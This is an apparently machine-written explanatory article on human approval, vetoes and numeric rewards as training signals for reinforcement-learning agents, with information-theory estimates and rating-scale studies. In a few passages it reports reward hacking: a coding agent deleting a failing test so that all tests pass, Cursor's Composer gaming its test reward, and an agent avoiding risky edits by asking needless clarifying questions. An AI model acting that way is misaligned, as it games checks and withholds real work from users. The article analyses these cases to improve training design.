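# Human Approval and Rejection of Agent Actions as a Training Signal, Compared with Numeric Reward

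## What approval, veto and numeric reward are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves by acting and receiving a signal about how well it acted. In most of the field the signal is a number, the reward, which a formula computes from results such as the points scored in a game, the distance a robot walked, or the number of tests a piece of code passed. A person can also supply the signal by watching the agent, or reading what it proposes to do, and approving or rejecting each action. A rejection that also stops the action is a veto. Engineers choose among these signals or mix them, and the choice affects what the agent learns to do and what it can break while it learns.

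### Reinforcement learning in outline

For example, a user might ask a language model agent to deal with a failing test, a short piece of code that runs part of a program and checks the result. The agent can read and edit the program's files and run commands. At each step it is in a state, which consists of the current files, the error message and the user's instructions. It chooses an action, such as opening a file or changing a line, which leads to a new state, where it chooses again. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses, usually a probability for each action in each state. An episode is one run from start to finish, here from the user's request until the agent hands back its work. The agent sees only part of the state, since it has not opened every file. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats the fully visible case as a simplification, but it is a common one, and the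 basic definitions are easiest to give for that case.

Each action brings a reward, which is a single number and is often zero. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, use the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as their running example: the state is the picture on the screen, the reward is the game score, and the score changes so rarely that the game is among the hardest for a learning agent. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards from the present step to the end of the episode, with later rewards usually counting for less:

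G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current action, r₁ is the reward for the next one, and γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, γ = 0.99 and the agent gets a reward of 1 at the end of the task. That reward is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 if the agent finishes in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent has a mild incentive to finish early. If γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the agent is called "myopic".

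Because the agent maximises the return, the reward for a single action can be a poor guide to whether the action was a good one. Opening a log file earns nothing, yet it may be the step that makes the repair possible. The action value, written Q(s, a), deals with this. It is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. The state value V(s) is the return to expect if the policy chooses the present action as well, so it is an average over the policy's choices. The advantage is the difference between the two:

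A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means the action is better than what the policy does on average in that state, and many training methods work by making such actions more likely.

These values are unknown at the start, and the agent estimates them from the results of actions it has tried. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate can settle on a mediocre one because a better one happened to give a low reward the first time. Exploration means trying actions whose value is not yet known. The simplest scheme takes a random action with some small probability ε and the action with the highest estimate otherwise. Another gives every action a probability that rises with its estimated value, and a "temperature" setting controls how strongly the choice favours actions with high estimates.

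A numeric reward and a person's yes or no both evaluate the action the agent took, but neither shows which action would have been best. A demonstration does show that, but it requires someone who can do the task. Zhang and colleagues compare a person who only evaluates to a sports coach, who usually cannot perform at the athlete's level but still gives useful feedback.

### The failing test

Suppose the agent has found the fault and has four options. It can edit the faulty function, or rewrite the whole module that contains it, which would also work. It can delete the test, after which no test fails, or it can ask the user what the function should do. Three signals are available: a reviewer's verdict, the same reviewer's score from 0 to 10, and an automatic reward of 1 if all the program's tests pass and 0 otherwise.

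| Action | Verdict | Human score | Automatic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the faulty function | yes | 9 | 1 |
| Rewrite the module | no | 4 | 1 |
| Delete the test | no | 0 | 1 |
| Ask the user | yes | 6 | 0 |

For simplicity, suppose each option ends the episode, so the return is a single reward, and the agent starts by choosing each of the four options equally often. The average automatic reward is then 0.75. Editing, rewriting and deleting each have an advantage of +0.25, and asking has −0.75. Training on this signal raises the probability of deleting the test as much as that of the proper repair, and it teaches the agent not to ask. With the human score, the average is 4.75, and the advantages are +4.25 for editing, −0.75 for rewriting, −4.75 for deleting and +1.25 for asking.

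An action's advantage also changes as the policy changes. When the agent edits the function 97 times out of 100 and tries each of the other options once, the average human score is 8.83. The reviewer still gives editing a 9, but its advantage is now only 0.17.

The automatic reward is plainly defective, because its formula checks only the tests that remain and so rewards deleting the test. But the reviewer's columns may also be wrong. The reviewer rejected a rewrite that would have worked, and the "no" is the same whether the reason was good or bad. The reviewer may have rejected it because a new module takes an hour to read and may break something that no test covers, or may have disliked the look of a long change and misjudged it.

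Makers of coding agents encounter both ends of this table. Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor, trained its Composer 2.5 model partly by removing a feature from a working codebase, having the agent rebuild it and using the tests as the reward. This led to reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through behaviour the designers did not want. An agent can also ask the user too much, the opposite of the problem in the table. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a version of the agent trained on users' responses, with part of the reward depending on the edits it made. The agent could not be penalised for code it never wrote, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor noticed that the agent was editing less often and changed the reward. Whether an agent asks too little or too much can depend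 on the reward that designers assign to a turn in which it changes nothing.

### Four differences

Feedback signals can differ in four ways: how many values they can take, where they come from, when they arrive, and whether they stop the action. People often compare "binary" feedback, a yes or no, with "scalar" feedback, a number, but these labels do not distinguish the four. The labels also overlap. A scalar is any single number, so a reward that is always 0 or 1 is both binary and scalar.

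"Binary" properly refers to the number of values a signal can take. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 141 papers, lists this as one of nine dimensions of human feedback. It distinguishes binary signals (thumbs up or down), discrete ones (a rating from 1 to 5) and continuous ones (the force with which someone pushes a robot's arm back into place). Approval need not be binary, since a reviewer can approve a little or a lot. The 4 and the 0 in the table, for example, are two grades of disapproval. The automatic reward shows that a measurement doesn't have to be finely graded either.

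A person's binary answer usually reaches the learner as a number, and someone has to choose that number. Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion to accept or ignore. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified version of the reward, in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model does best to show nothing below that. The engineers set this threshold through their choice of reward values.

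A training signal can come from a person or from a measurement. A person can consider things that nobody wrote into a formula, such as whether a change is pleasant to maintain. A measurement is easy to repeat and isn't affected by fatigue. The same learner can use both. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes the most common arrangement as a sum, R′ = R + F, in which R is the reward from the environment and F is an extra reward from the user. Other systems use only the human part. Some signals combine human judgment and measurement. A reward model is software that developers train on human judgments to predict what a person would say. Cursor also tracks Composer partly by whether the agent's edits persist in the codebase, which is a measurement of what people did.

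A reviewer has to predict an action's effects before it runs but can inspect them afterwards. Even then, the reviewer may judge a finished edit by reading it, without running the program. Proposals for approval-directed agents describe agents that would choose the action an overseer would rate most highly in advance. In these proposals, leaving results out of the judgment matters more than when the judgment is made. Unlike a reviewer's judgment, test results can exist only once there is something to test.

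The term "binary feedback" obscures, above all, the fact that a veto stops the action. Metz and colleagues class an intervention as a binary value, along with the thumbs up and the thumbs down. This is correct as a count of the possible answers, but only an intervention changes what happens next. If the reviewer gives a thumbs down to the deletion of the test, the test is already gone and the automatic reward of 1 is already recorded. A veto prevents both. But if the reviewer vetoes the rewrite, nobody finds out that it would have worked.

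Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has used vetoes from both people and software. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a manual mode, in which the user approves or refuses a command before it runs, and an automatic mode, in which a classifier blocks commands that look destructive or irreversible. Either kind of veto stops one command, but it changes the agent's policy only if the developer records it and trains on it.

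The four properties combine almost freely:

| Signal | Possible values | Source | When | Stops the action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down on a finished edit | 2 | person | after | no |
| Score from 0 to 10 on a finished edit | 11 | person | after | no |
| Permission prompt for a command | 2 | person | before | yes, if refused |
| Score from 0 to 10 on a plan that needs at least a 5 to go ahead | 11 | person | before | yes, below 5 |
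| Whether all tests pass | 2 | measurement | after | no |
| Share of tests that pass | many | measurement | after | no |
| Classifier that screens commands | 2 | software | before | yes, if it flags one |

The properties in the table can occur in any combination, except that a signal that arrives after an action has finished cannot stop it. A judgment that comes earlier may still be purely advisory. An experiment that compares permission prompts with test results varies every property in the table except the number of values, so a difference in outcome would be weak evidence about the effect of binary feedback itself.

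### From Cobot to the accept button

Human-given reward goes back at least to Cobot, a software agent in the text-based online community LambdaMOO, which Arzate Cruz and Igarashi count among the first systems to include a person in the learning loop. *Cobot* (2001), by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, reports that any user could type "reward" or "punish" to send the agent a positive or negative number, and that hugging or spanking it also counted, with less weight. In five months of 2000, Cobot took 63,123 unprompted actions and received 3,171 such judgments from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions. Zhang and colleagues describe how later systems interpreted this kind of signal differently. TAMER (2009) treated it as something like an action value, a 2011 system by Pilarski and colleagues treated it as a plain reward of +0.5 or −0.5, with silence as zero, and COACH (2017) treated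 it as an advantage. Also in 2017, Christiano and colleagues asked people which of two clips of behaviour, each a second or two long, they preferred, and in 2018 Saunders and colleagues had people block catastrophic actions in Atari games. Comparisons between two outputs then became the standard way to fine-tune language models on human judgments, and Metz and colleagues complain that many people take "human feedback" to mean only such comparisons. Coding tools have since returned to plain yes-or-no judgments on a far larger scale. Cursor's Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson and colleagues, and learns from which suggestions programmers accept. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans, and in August 2026 the company began to make a classifier the default in place of the prompts.

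## How much a yes or no tells the learner

Information theory measures a signal by how much it reduces the receiver's uncertainty, and its unit is the bit. A yes-or-no answer conveys one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand. In general, an answer to which the learner gave probability p conveys −log₂ p bits, so a surprising answer conveys more than an expected one. The average over the two answers is the entropy of the verdict, and a verdict cannot convey more than this on average:

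H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the chance of a yes.

| Chance of a yes | Bits from a yes | Bits from a no | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 97% | 0.04 | 5.06 | 0.19 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |

Even an attentive reviewer's verdicts teach the learner little if 99% of them are approvals, because the learner could have guessed almost all of them. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. At that rate, an average answer gives the learner at most 0.19 bits, and nearly four fifths of that comes from the refusals. At the 39% rejection rate for plans, the average is at most 0.96 bits. The learner gains less than these maximums if it can already tell from a command whether the user will refuse it.

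A yes and a no usually give the learner different amounts of information. Suppose that exactly one of ten actions is acceptable and that the learner thinks each is equally likely to be the one. Its uncertainty is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. A rejection leaves nine candidates and reduces the uncertainty to 3.17 bits, a gain of 0.15. An approval identifies the acceptable action, a gain of 3.32 bits. Because most first tries will be rejected, the average gain from the first answer is only 0.47 bits. A demonstration of the right action would always provide all 3.32. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post, describes 60 training runs on a similar task, memorising a number between 1 and N. Consistent with the theory, a learner that saw the number needed a roughly constant number of episodes, while one that was told only "right" or "wrong" needed more episodes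 in proportion to N.

### Errors and finer scales

Reviewer mistakes reduce the information a verdict can carry. Suppose yes and no are equally likely, and the reviewer presses the wrong button one time in ten. After each verdict, the learner still faces a 10% chance that the reviewer meant the opposite, an uncertainty of H(0.1) = 0.47 bits. Each verdict therefore conveys 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, and the learner needs almost twice as many verdicts for the same information. If the reviewer means to approve nine actions in ten, the same error rate reduces the information per verdict from 0.47 bits to 0.21.

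A score from 0 to 10 has eleven possible values. If the reviewer uses them all equally often and never errs, each score conveys log₂ 11 = 3.46 bits, about as much as three and a half yes-or-no verdicts can convey at most. Few reviewers use a scale so evenly. If all the scores are 7, 8 or 9, each conveys at most log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. Errors reduce the information further. Suppose the reviewer is equally likely to give the score the work deserves, one point more or one point less, with anything below 0 recorded as 0 and anything above 10 as 10. If the work deserves every score equally often, the information falls from 3.46 bits to 2.0. If it deserves only 7, 8 or 9, each equally often, the information falls from 1.58 bits to 0.61.

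The reviewer's score conveys less than the one bit of an error-free yes or no at even odds, but that comparison is unfair because the same reviewer's verdicts would also be noisy. If this reviewer says yes whenever they would have given a score of 8 or more, the verdict conveys 0.31 bits, half as much as the score. Reducing a score to a verdict can't add information, so a scale is worse than two buttons only if it makes people judge less consistently. Experiments on reviewers are needed to test whether it does.

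### What a threshold hides

Suppose the reviewer approves every action worth more than 5 on a private scale from 0 to 10. In the failing-test example, the reviewer approves editing the function (9) and asking the user (6), and rejects rewriting the module (4) and deleting the test (0). If the reviewer is perfectly consistent, the learner can't work out the order within each group or the size of the differences from any number of verdicts. It won't learn, for example, that editing is better than asking, or that deleting is much worse than rewriting.

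This matters when an action can turn out well or badly. Compare an action that always leads to a result worth 6 with one that leads to a 10 or a 4 with equal chance. A reviewer who judges the results approves the first action every time and the second only half the time. An agent that maximises its approval rate therefore chooses the first, while one that maximises its average score chooses the second, which is worth 7 on average.

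A threshold can also make an agent seek risk. If approval requires a score above 5, an option that always scores 5 is never approved, while a gamble that scores 6 four times in five and 0 otherwise is approved 80% of the time, even though its average score is only 4.8. An agent trained on approval will avoid risk when it has a safe option just above the threshold and seek risk when its safe options are just below it. The designer may want either behaviour. If a program works only when it scores above 5, the approval rate may be a better objective than the average score.

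A choice between two options has the same defect, since it shows which one the person prefers but not by how much. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) replaces the choice with a slider. A robot shows the user two paths, and the user moves the slider further towards the better one the stronger the preference. The robot assumes that the user's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the goal, and tries to find the weights. A plain choice rules out only the weights under which the other path would be better. If there are two weights, this leaves all the points on one side of a line, whereas an exact slider position leaves only the points on a single line. Wilde and colleagues proved that, without noise, the slider's worst-case error is never larger than that of a choice on the same pair of paths. The slider was also more effective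 in simulations, and two user studies suggested the same. It still can't distinguish between preferences beyond a certain strength, because the user can only push it to the end.

### How noise reveals size

Real reviewers waver over close cases, and their wavering gives back some of what the threshold hides. A common model of this makes the chance of approval rise smoothly with the value of the action:

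p = 1/(1 + exp(−b(v − t)))

Here v is what the action is worth to the reviewer, t is the threshold at which a yes and a no are equally likely, and b is how sharply the reviewer distinguishes values near it. With t = 5 and b = 1, the reviewer approves an action worth 0 in 0.7% of cases, one worth 4 in 27%, one worth 6 in 73% and one worth 9 in 98%. A learner that has seen enough verdicts on the same action can reverse the formula:

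v = t + ln(p/(1 − p))/b

So if 73% of the verdicts on an action are yes, the action is worth 6. A learner that does not know b and t can still recover the order of the actions and the relative sizes of the gaps between their values.

Approval rates can reveal a difference in value between two actions only if the reviewer's errors depend on those values. A reviewer who presses the wrong button one time in ten, whatever the action, approves an action worth 6 and an action worth 9 both 90% of the time, so the learner can't tell from the approval rates which is better.

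Verdicts also distinguish values best near the threshold. To tell an action worth 5 from one worth 6 with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors between their approval rates), the learner needs about 33 verdicts on each. For a 9 and a 10 it needs about 760, because the reviewer approves of both almost every time. A numeric score could separate them in a few tries. The learner also has to convert approval rates back into values before it averages over a gamble's outcomes. With b = 1, the gamble on a 10 or a 4 has an approval rate of 63%, so an agent that maximises approval still takes the sure 6, at 73%. With a less decisive reviewer, for whom b is below about 0.63, the gamble has the higher approval rate. At b = 0.5 its rate is 65%, against 62% for the sure 6. At b = 0.1 the curve is almost straight between 4 and 10, so the approval rate follows the average value, but each verdict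 is nearly random.

### Feedback as evidence about a hidden reward

The formula does not say where the threshold comes from. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give an answer as part of a general account of human feedback. They assume that the person has a hidden reward, a function that gives each possible course of action a number for how much the person wants it. The learner never sees this function. It sees the person choose among options, usually but not always picking the one with the highest reward, and treats each choice as evidence. To interpret a kind of feedback, the designer has to specify which options the person was choosing from and which course of action each option stands for. The chance of choosing option c is then

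P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′))

where r(c) is the hidden reward of the course of action that c stands for, the sum runs over all the options, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best one.

For reward and punishment there are two options. People tend to reward and punish an agent according to how well it did relative to their expectations, so Jeon and colleagues let "reward" stand for what the agent did and "punish" for what the person expected it to do, instead of reading them literally as the numbers +1 and −1. With two options, the formula for P(c) becomes the approval formula above, with β as b and the reward of the expected behaviour as t. Because the threshold is the reviewer's expectation, a reviewer who expected little can approve an action and then reject the same action a month later, when the agent has improved and the reviewer expects more.

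Switching a robot off can be read in the same way. The person chooses between pressing the button, which represents the robot staying where it is, and doing nothing, which represents it carrying on. If the person presses the button, the robot infers that what it was about to do was probably worse than staying still. The same reading fits a veto. It also makes silence informative, since a person who lets the robot continue probably thinks that continuing is at least as good as stopping. That inference fails if the person wasn't watching. More generally, Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that when nobody states the options, the designer may guess them wrongly, and the learner then draws the wrong conclusion from correct data.

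Suppose the reviewer in the failing-test example expected a small edit and rejects the rewrite of the module. The learner starts with two explanations it considers equally likely. Either the reviewer cares about short changes, and the edit is worth 5 and the rewrite 2, or the reviewer cares only about whether the program works, and both are worth 5. With β = 1, the chance of a no is 95% under the first explanation and 50% under the second. One rejection therefore raises the probability of the first explanation from 50% to 66%, and a second, independent rejection of a similar rewrite raises it to 78%. A demonstration or a correction would enter the same calculation with its own set of options, which is the framework's main practical advantage over methods that assign each button a fixed number. The learner can also calculate which kind of feedback would be most informative next. In experiments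 by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the best choice while the learner knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better later.

### What the reviewer knows

A verdict can be excellent evidence of what the reviewer wants while providing little information about what the action did. Suppose the reviewer reads an edit but does not run the program. Whether the edit works can then affect the verdict only through what the reviewer saw on the page. The verdict therefore cannot carry more information about the result than the page did, by a theorem called the data processing inequality.

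Suppose that half of all edits work. For half of the edits, the code gives the reviewer a good clue, and the reviewer is right 90% of the time. For the other half, the code gives no clue, and the reviewer guesses. The reviewer is then right 70% of the time overall, so a verdict conveys 1 − H(0.7) = 0.12 bits about whether the edit works. Adding a "can't tell" button would more than double that, to 0.27 bits, because the learner could ignore the guesses. The reviewer has no more information than this, so a hundred-point scale would add nothing further, and neither would a hundred reviewers who all drew the same conclusions from the same code. Running the edited program would convey the whole bit, provided the test correctly checks whether the edit works.

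The same theorem limits what a reward model can learn from verdicts. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) describe the designer's feedback as a message of k bits, from which the learner constructs its own version of the reward. They show that this version contains at most k bits of information about the true reward. So a thousand yes-or-no verdicts can supply at most a thousand bits about what the designer wants, beyond what the learner already knew or assumed.

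### Fifty steps and one number

Most tasks take many actions. If an agent takes 50 steps to repair a program, a verdict on each step could convey up to 50 bits in total. One pass or fail at the end conveys at most 1 bit, and a final score from 0 to 10 at most 3.46. The advantage of step verdicts is usually smaller than the gap between these maximums. If 98% of steps are acceptable, each verdict conveys 0.14 bits on average, or 7 bits for the whole episode. But step verdicts can identify the bad step, unlike one number at the end. Picking out one step among 50 takes log₂ 50 = 5.64 bits. Jeon and colleagues suggest a way to get this kind of information with fewer answers, by having the person look at the whole episode and mark its best segment. If a segment is one step long, that single answer conveys up to 5.64 bits.

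Working out which actions deserve the credit or blame for a result is called credit assignment. Policy-gradient methods, the usual way to train language models on outcome rewards, handle it crudely. They let the policy run, compare the episode's reward with an average, and then adjust the policy's parameters in proportion to

A·(g₁ + g₂ + … + g₅₀)

Here A is the episode's advantage, the result of that comparison, and each g is the direction to move the parameters to make that step more likely. *ARCA* (2026) describes the common practice for language models, which is to apply the same A to every token (a word or piece of a word). If an episode fails after 49 good steps and one that deletes a test, training makes all 50 less likely.

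Training over many episodes corrects this. A harmless step appears in both successes and failures, so its upward and downward adjustments cancel. The deletion appears mostly in failures, so its downward adjustments accumulate, and the agent learns to avoid it without anyone identifying it as the cause of the failures. Verdicts on each step would teach this in fewer episodes if the reviewer knew which steps were good. But a reviewer who sees no point in opening a log file will reject that step every time, and more verdicts will not correct the mistake.

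### One bit per episode

The gap between many signals and one is much wider for language models, because an episode may run to thousands of tokens. Every token carries information in supervised training, where the model learns to reproduce given text. In policy-gradient training, feedback enters only through the advantage, which John Schulman and colleagues put at roughly one bit per episode in *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines. They concluded that such training should need few trainable weights. They tested this with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a much smaller set of added weights, called an adapter. Their training run used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. The smallest ordinary adapter for that model has 3 million parameters, so they expected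 it to be large enough, and it performed as well as training all 8 billion of the model's parameters. The argument depends on the number of values the reward can take, so it applies as much to a reviewer's verdict as to an automatic check of the answer.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used yes-or-no verdicts to train only 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, of a 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 76% to 91%, while supervised training of the same parameters reached 83%. Some of the gain may be superficial, since in a second set-up the untrained model scored 88% and the trained one 92%. Training used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes, and so produced 90,000 verdicts, yet the result fits into 208 bits. Most of the information the verdicts could have conveyed was either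 repeated or not needed by the model.

Morris and colleagues explain why so little information can be enough. A demonstration mixes the useful part of a solution with its wording and other accidental details, without marking which parts are useful. A reward carries little information, but it leaves out those irrelevant details. Features of an attempt that affect success correlate with the reward, and the rest average out as the model makes new attempts.

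Toby Ord took a less favourable view of right-or-wrong feedback in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025). A model gains perhaps 3 bits from each token it learns to predict late in pretraining. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens before learning whether its answer was right gains less than one bit in total, and on long agent tasks a model may gain one bit per million tokens. Ord expected this kind of training to produce depth in narrow areas at the expense of breadth. A more finely graded reward might help, but he doubted that a reward stored as a 32-bit number would give a model more than a few useful bits.

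The weak point of the argument is its assumption that few bits mean little improvement. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives a counterexample. Choosing the best of eight trained models takes at most three bits, yet a single bit can decide between a perfect candidate and a poor one. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning often produces large gains in as few as ten training steps, which would be impossible if only the number of bits mattered. The essay's explanation is that the bits from a reward all concern success at the task, while most of the bits in ordinary text concern something else. It does accept that the shortage of bits is real, and that rewards can adjust a model that already succeeds occasionally but could not teach a language from scratch.

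In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) tested the one-bit argument by measuring how many bits a model had stored about its training examples. They trained two copies of a small language model on the same 2,000 addition problems. One copy learned from the answers. The other learned through GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples several attempts at each problem and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It made eight attempts per problem, and the only feedback was whether each was right. Accuracy rose from 77% to about 94% in both copies, but the copy trained on answers had stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples, while the GRPO copy had stored about 57.

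In a second task, Tan and colleagues hid random secret codes among the training answers. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes, and GRPO stored none, because the model had to guess a code before it could get a reward for it. For a code that appeared 64 times in the training data, at most ten of the model's 1,536 attempts were right. It never guessed an eight-digit code. These tasks were small and artificial, but they show that a yes, though limited to one bit, can reinforce a whole answer of any length if the model already produces it often, because the content comes from the model. The model gets a long series of rejections when it almost never produces the right answer, and each rejection carries almost no information.

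Designers can therefore get more from each verdict by choosing what to ask about. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) makes the general point that how efficiently an agent learns from data depends on what information it seeks, how it seeks it and what it retains. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues applied this to coding agents that make eight attempts at each task and learn whether each one passed. If four of the eight pass, the entropy is 1 bit per attempt; if one passes, it is 0.54 bits; and if all pass or all fail, there is nothing to compare, so the trainer discards the group. To move the pass rate towards 50%, the researchers started new attempts partway through a successful attempt when the agent mostly failed a task, and partway through a failed attempt when it mostly passed. The agents reached about the same scores 1.55 to 2.01 times as fast.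 Entropy may not be the whole explanation, because part of the saving came from not having to generate the opening steps again, and some other measures of the training signal, such as the number of pairs of one success and one failure, also peak at 50%.

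## Collecting judgments: two buttons or a scale

A score can convey more than a verdict of good or bad, but only if people use the scale consistently enough. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, tested this with 90 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers watched three-second clips of a robot arm trying to reach and press a green button. Each clip showed a single move, such as a few centimetres to the left, and workers had to judge it before seeing the next. Half of them could answer only "good" or "bad", and the other half picked a number from 0 to 10. Everyone judged 100 clips, then judged the same 100 again in the same order. The workers did not know the clips were repeated, and three roboticists who tried the study beforehand did not notice.

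Workers with two buttons gave a clip the same verdict both times in 76.3% of cases. Workers with the scale repeated their exact score in only 25.2% of cases, but they came within one point in 58.2% and within two points in 77.7%. The 77.7% does not differ significantly from the 76.3% for the buttons. Much of the scale's inconsistency therefore consisted of small shifts in score. The scale also took almost no extra time. The average session lasted 29 minutes 56 seconds with the scale and 29 minutes 22 seconds with the buttons, a difference of 0.17 seconds per clip.

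### Agreement by luck

A tolerance of two points is generous. For a score in the middle of the scale, it accepts five of the eleven possible answers. A fair comparison has to allow for the agreement that luck would produce, and the usual correction is

corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

This is 0 for random answers and 1 for perfect agreement. If workers answered at random and used every answer equally often, the results would be:

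| Measure | Observed | Chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 76.3% | 50.0% | 0.53 |
| Same score | 25.2% | 9.1% | 0.18 |
| Scores within one point | 58.2% | 25.6% | 0.44 |
| Scores within two points | 77.7% | 40.5% | 0.63 |

On these assumptions, the scale with a two-point tolerance is slightly more consistent than the buttons, but few people use every answer equally often. Someone who answers "good" 80% of the time would agree with themselves by chance on 68% of clips, so an observed agreement of 76.3% would be only 0.26 after correcting for chance. Someone who gives only scores from 5 to 9, each equally often, would land within two points by chance 76% of the time, so an observed 77.7% would be only 0.07 after correction. The correction should use each worker's own spread of answers, so the group averages can't show which format was more consistent.

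If each worker had a fixed opinion of every clip and sometimes pressed the wrong button at random, the 76.3% agreement on verdicts would imply an error rate of about 14%. When approval and rejection are equally likely, a verdict with that error rate conveys 0.42 bits.

Because consistent answers can still be wrong, Yu and colleagues compared the judgments with three quantities that learning algorithms try to estimate from feedback: the value of the action, its rank among the available actions, and its advantage. They found no significant difference between the two formats on any of the three. With only 45 workers in each group, a modest difference in either direction is still possible.

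### Turning scores into weighted verdicts

Many algorithms that learn from people need to know whether feedback is positive or negative, and a score of 6 does not settle that. It may be praise from one reviewer and a complaint from another. Yu and colleagues wrote a filter called STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics) that sorts each reviewer's scores into a positive and a negative group:

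1. It puts each of the first 20 scores in the positive group if the score is above the average, and in the negative group otherwise.
2. It tries each later score in both groups and keeps the arrangement that leaves the groups further apart. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance by which the scores in one group would have to move to match the other group. If every score in one group is higher than every score in the other, this is simply the difference between the two averages.
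3. It gives the score a weight. A score between the two groups' averages gets a weight below 1, and a score on the far side of its own group's average gets a weight above 1.
4. If the score lies within three standard deviations of both averages, the groups overlap too much. The filter then moves the lowest positive score to the negative group and the highest negative score to the positive group, unless the new score is itself one of these.
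5. It passes the weight to the learner, with a plus or minus sign, in place of the original score.

Suppose a strict reviewer's positive group is 7, 8 and 9 and the negative group is 2, 3 and 4. Adding a new rating of 6 to the positive group would leave the two averages 4.5 apart, and adding it to the negative group would leave them 4.25 apart, so step 2 treats it as positive. If a generous reviewer's positive group is 9, 9 and 10 and the negative group is 6, 7 and 7, step 2 treats the same 6 as negative, because that leaves the averages 2.83 apart instead of 1.83.

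To test the filter, the researchers used the TAMER algorithm to train a separate model on each worker's feedback, then ran each model ten times on the real robot. Returns could range from −50 to 14. Models trained on filtered scores averaged 4.22 points more than models trained on verdicts, and 5.12 more than models trained on raw scores with 5 subtracted. Models trained on raw scores therefore did about 0.9 points worse than models trained on verdicts. Two simple ways of turning scores into verdicts also did worse than real verdicts, by 0.77 points when scores were split at 5 and by 1.85 points when they were split at the average of the last 20 scores.

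So the scale was better only with the right processing. The comparison may also overstate its advantage, because the researchers didn't filter the verdicts in a similar way and tested STEADY on the same data that had suggested the idea. On the other hand, they deliberately made the scale harder to interpret by leaving out negative numbers. Negative numbers encourage people to separate good from bad, which the researchers thought would give the scale an unfair advantage. A designer who wants good training data has no reason to avoid that advantage, and a scale from −5 to 5 could make part of STEADY's processing unnecessary.

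### Sliders and rating classes

In the slider experiments of Wilde and colleagues, the slider also improved the robot's estimate of users' preferences more than it improved the robot's behaviour. They compared the slider with a choice between path A, path B and "about equal", simulating 284 users for each method. They measured how closely the robot's estimate matched a user's true weights, where 1 is a perfect match. After 20 well-chosen questions, the match was 0.77 with choices and 0.86 with the slider. The robot's planned paths then achieved 97% of the best possible reward with choices and 100% with the slider.

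The simulated users placed the slider with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a range from −1 to 1. Pilot trials suggested a standard deviation of 0.35 for real people. In two studies, with 18 and 14 participants, people taught a robot how to serve a drink. Ten slider answers predicted a participant's later answers better than ten choices did. But the participants did not rate the resulting behaviour significantly higher, and they found the slider slightly harder to use. Wilde and colleagues suggest that a more complex task might be needed to show a difference in behaviour.

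The number of rating classes on a scale matters too. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) varied it from two to eight. One of the researchers rated short clips of a simulated running robot, with three training runs for each number of classes. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. The researchers explain the drop at eight by people's difficulty in giving that many classes distinct meanings. One rater and three runs per setting are weak evidence for an exact range. Human confusion also can't be the only reason extra classes sometimes hurt. With computer-generated ratings, more classes improved results for a simulated walker but worsened them for a four-legged robot, possibly because the boundaries between the classes were in the wrong places.

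For human ratings, the method sets these boundaries from the data. If a reviewer calls 30% of clips "bad", the method places the lowest boundary so that 30% of the reward model's predictions fall below it. Like STEADY, the method adapts to strict or generous reviewers without requiring them to state their thresholds.

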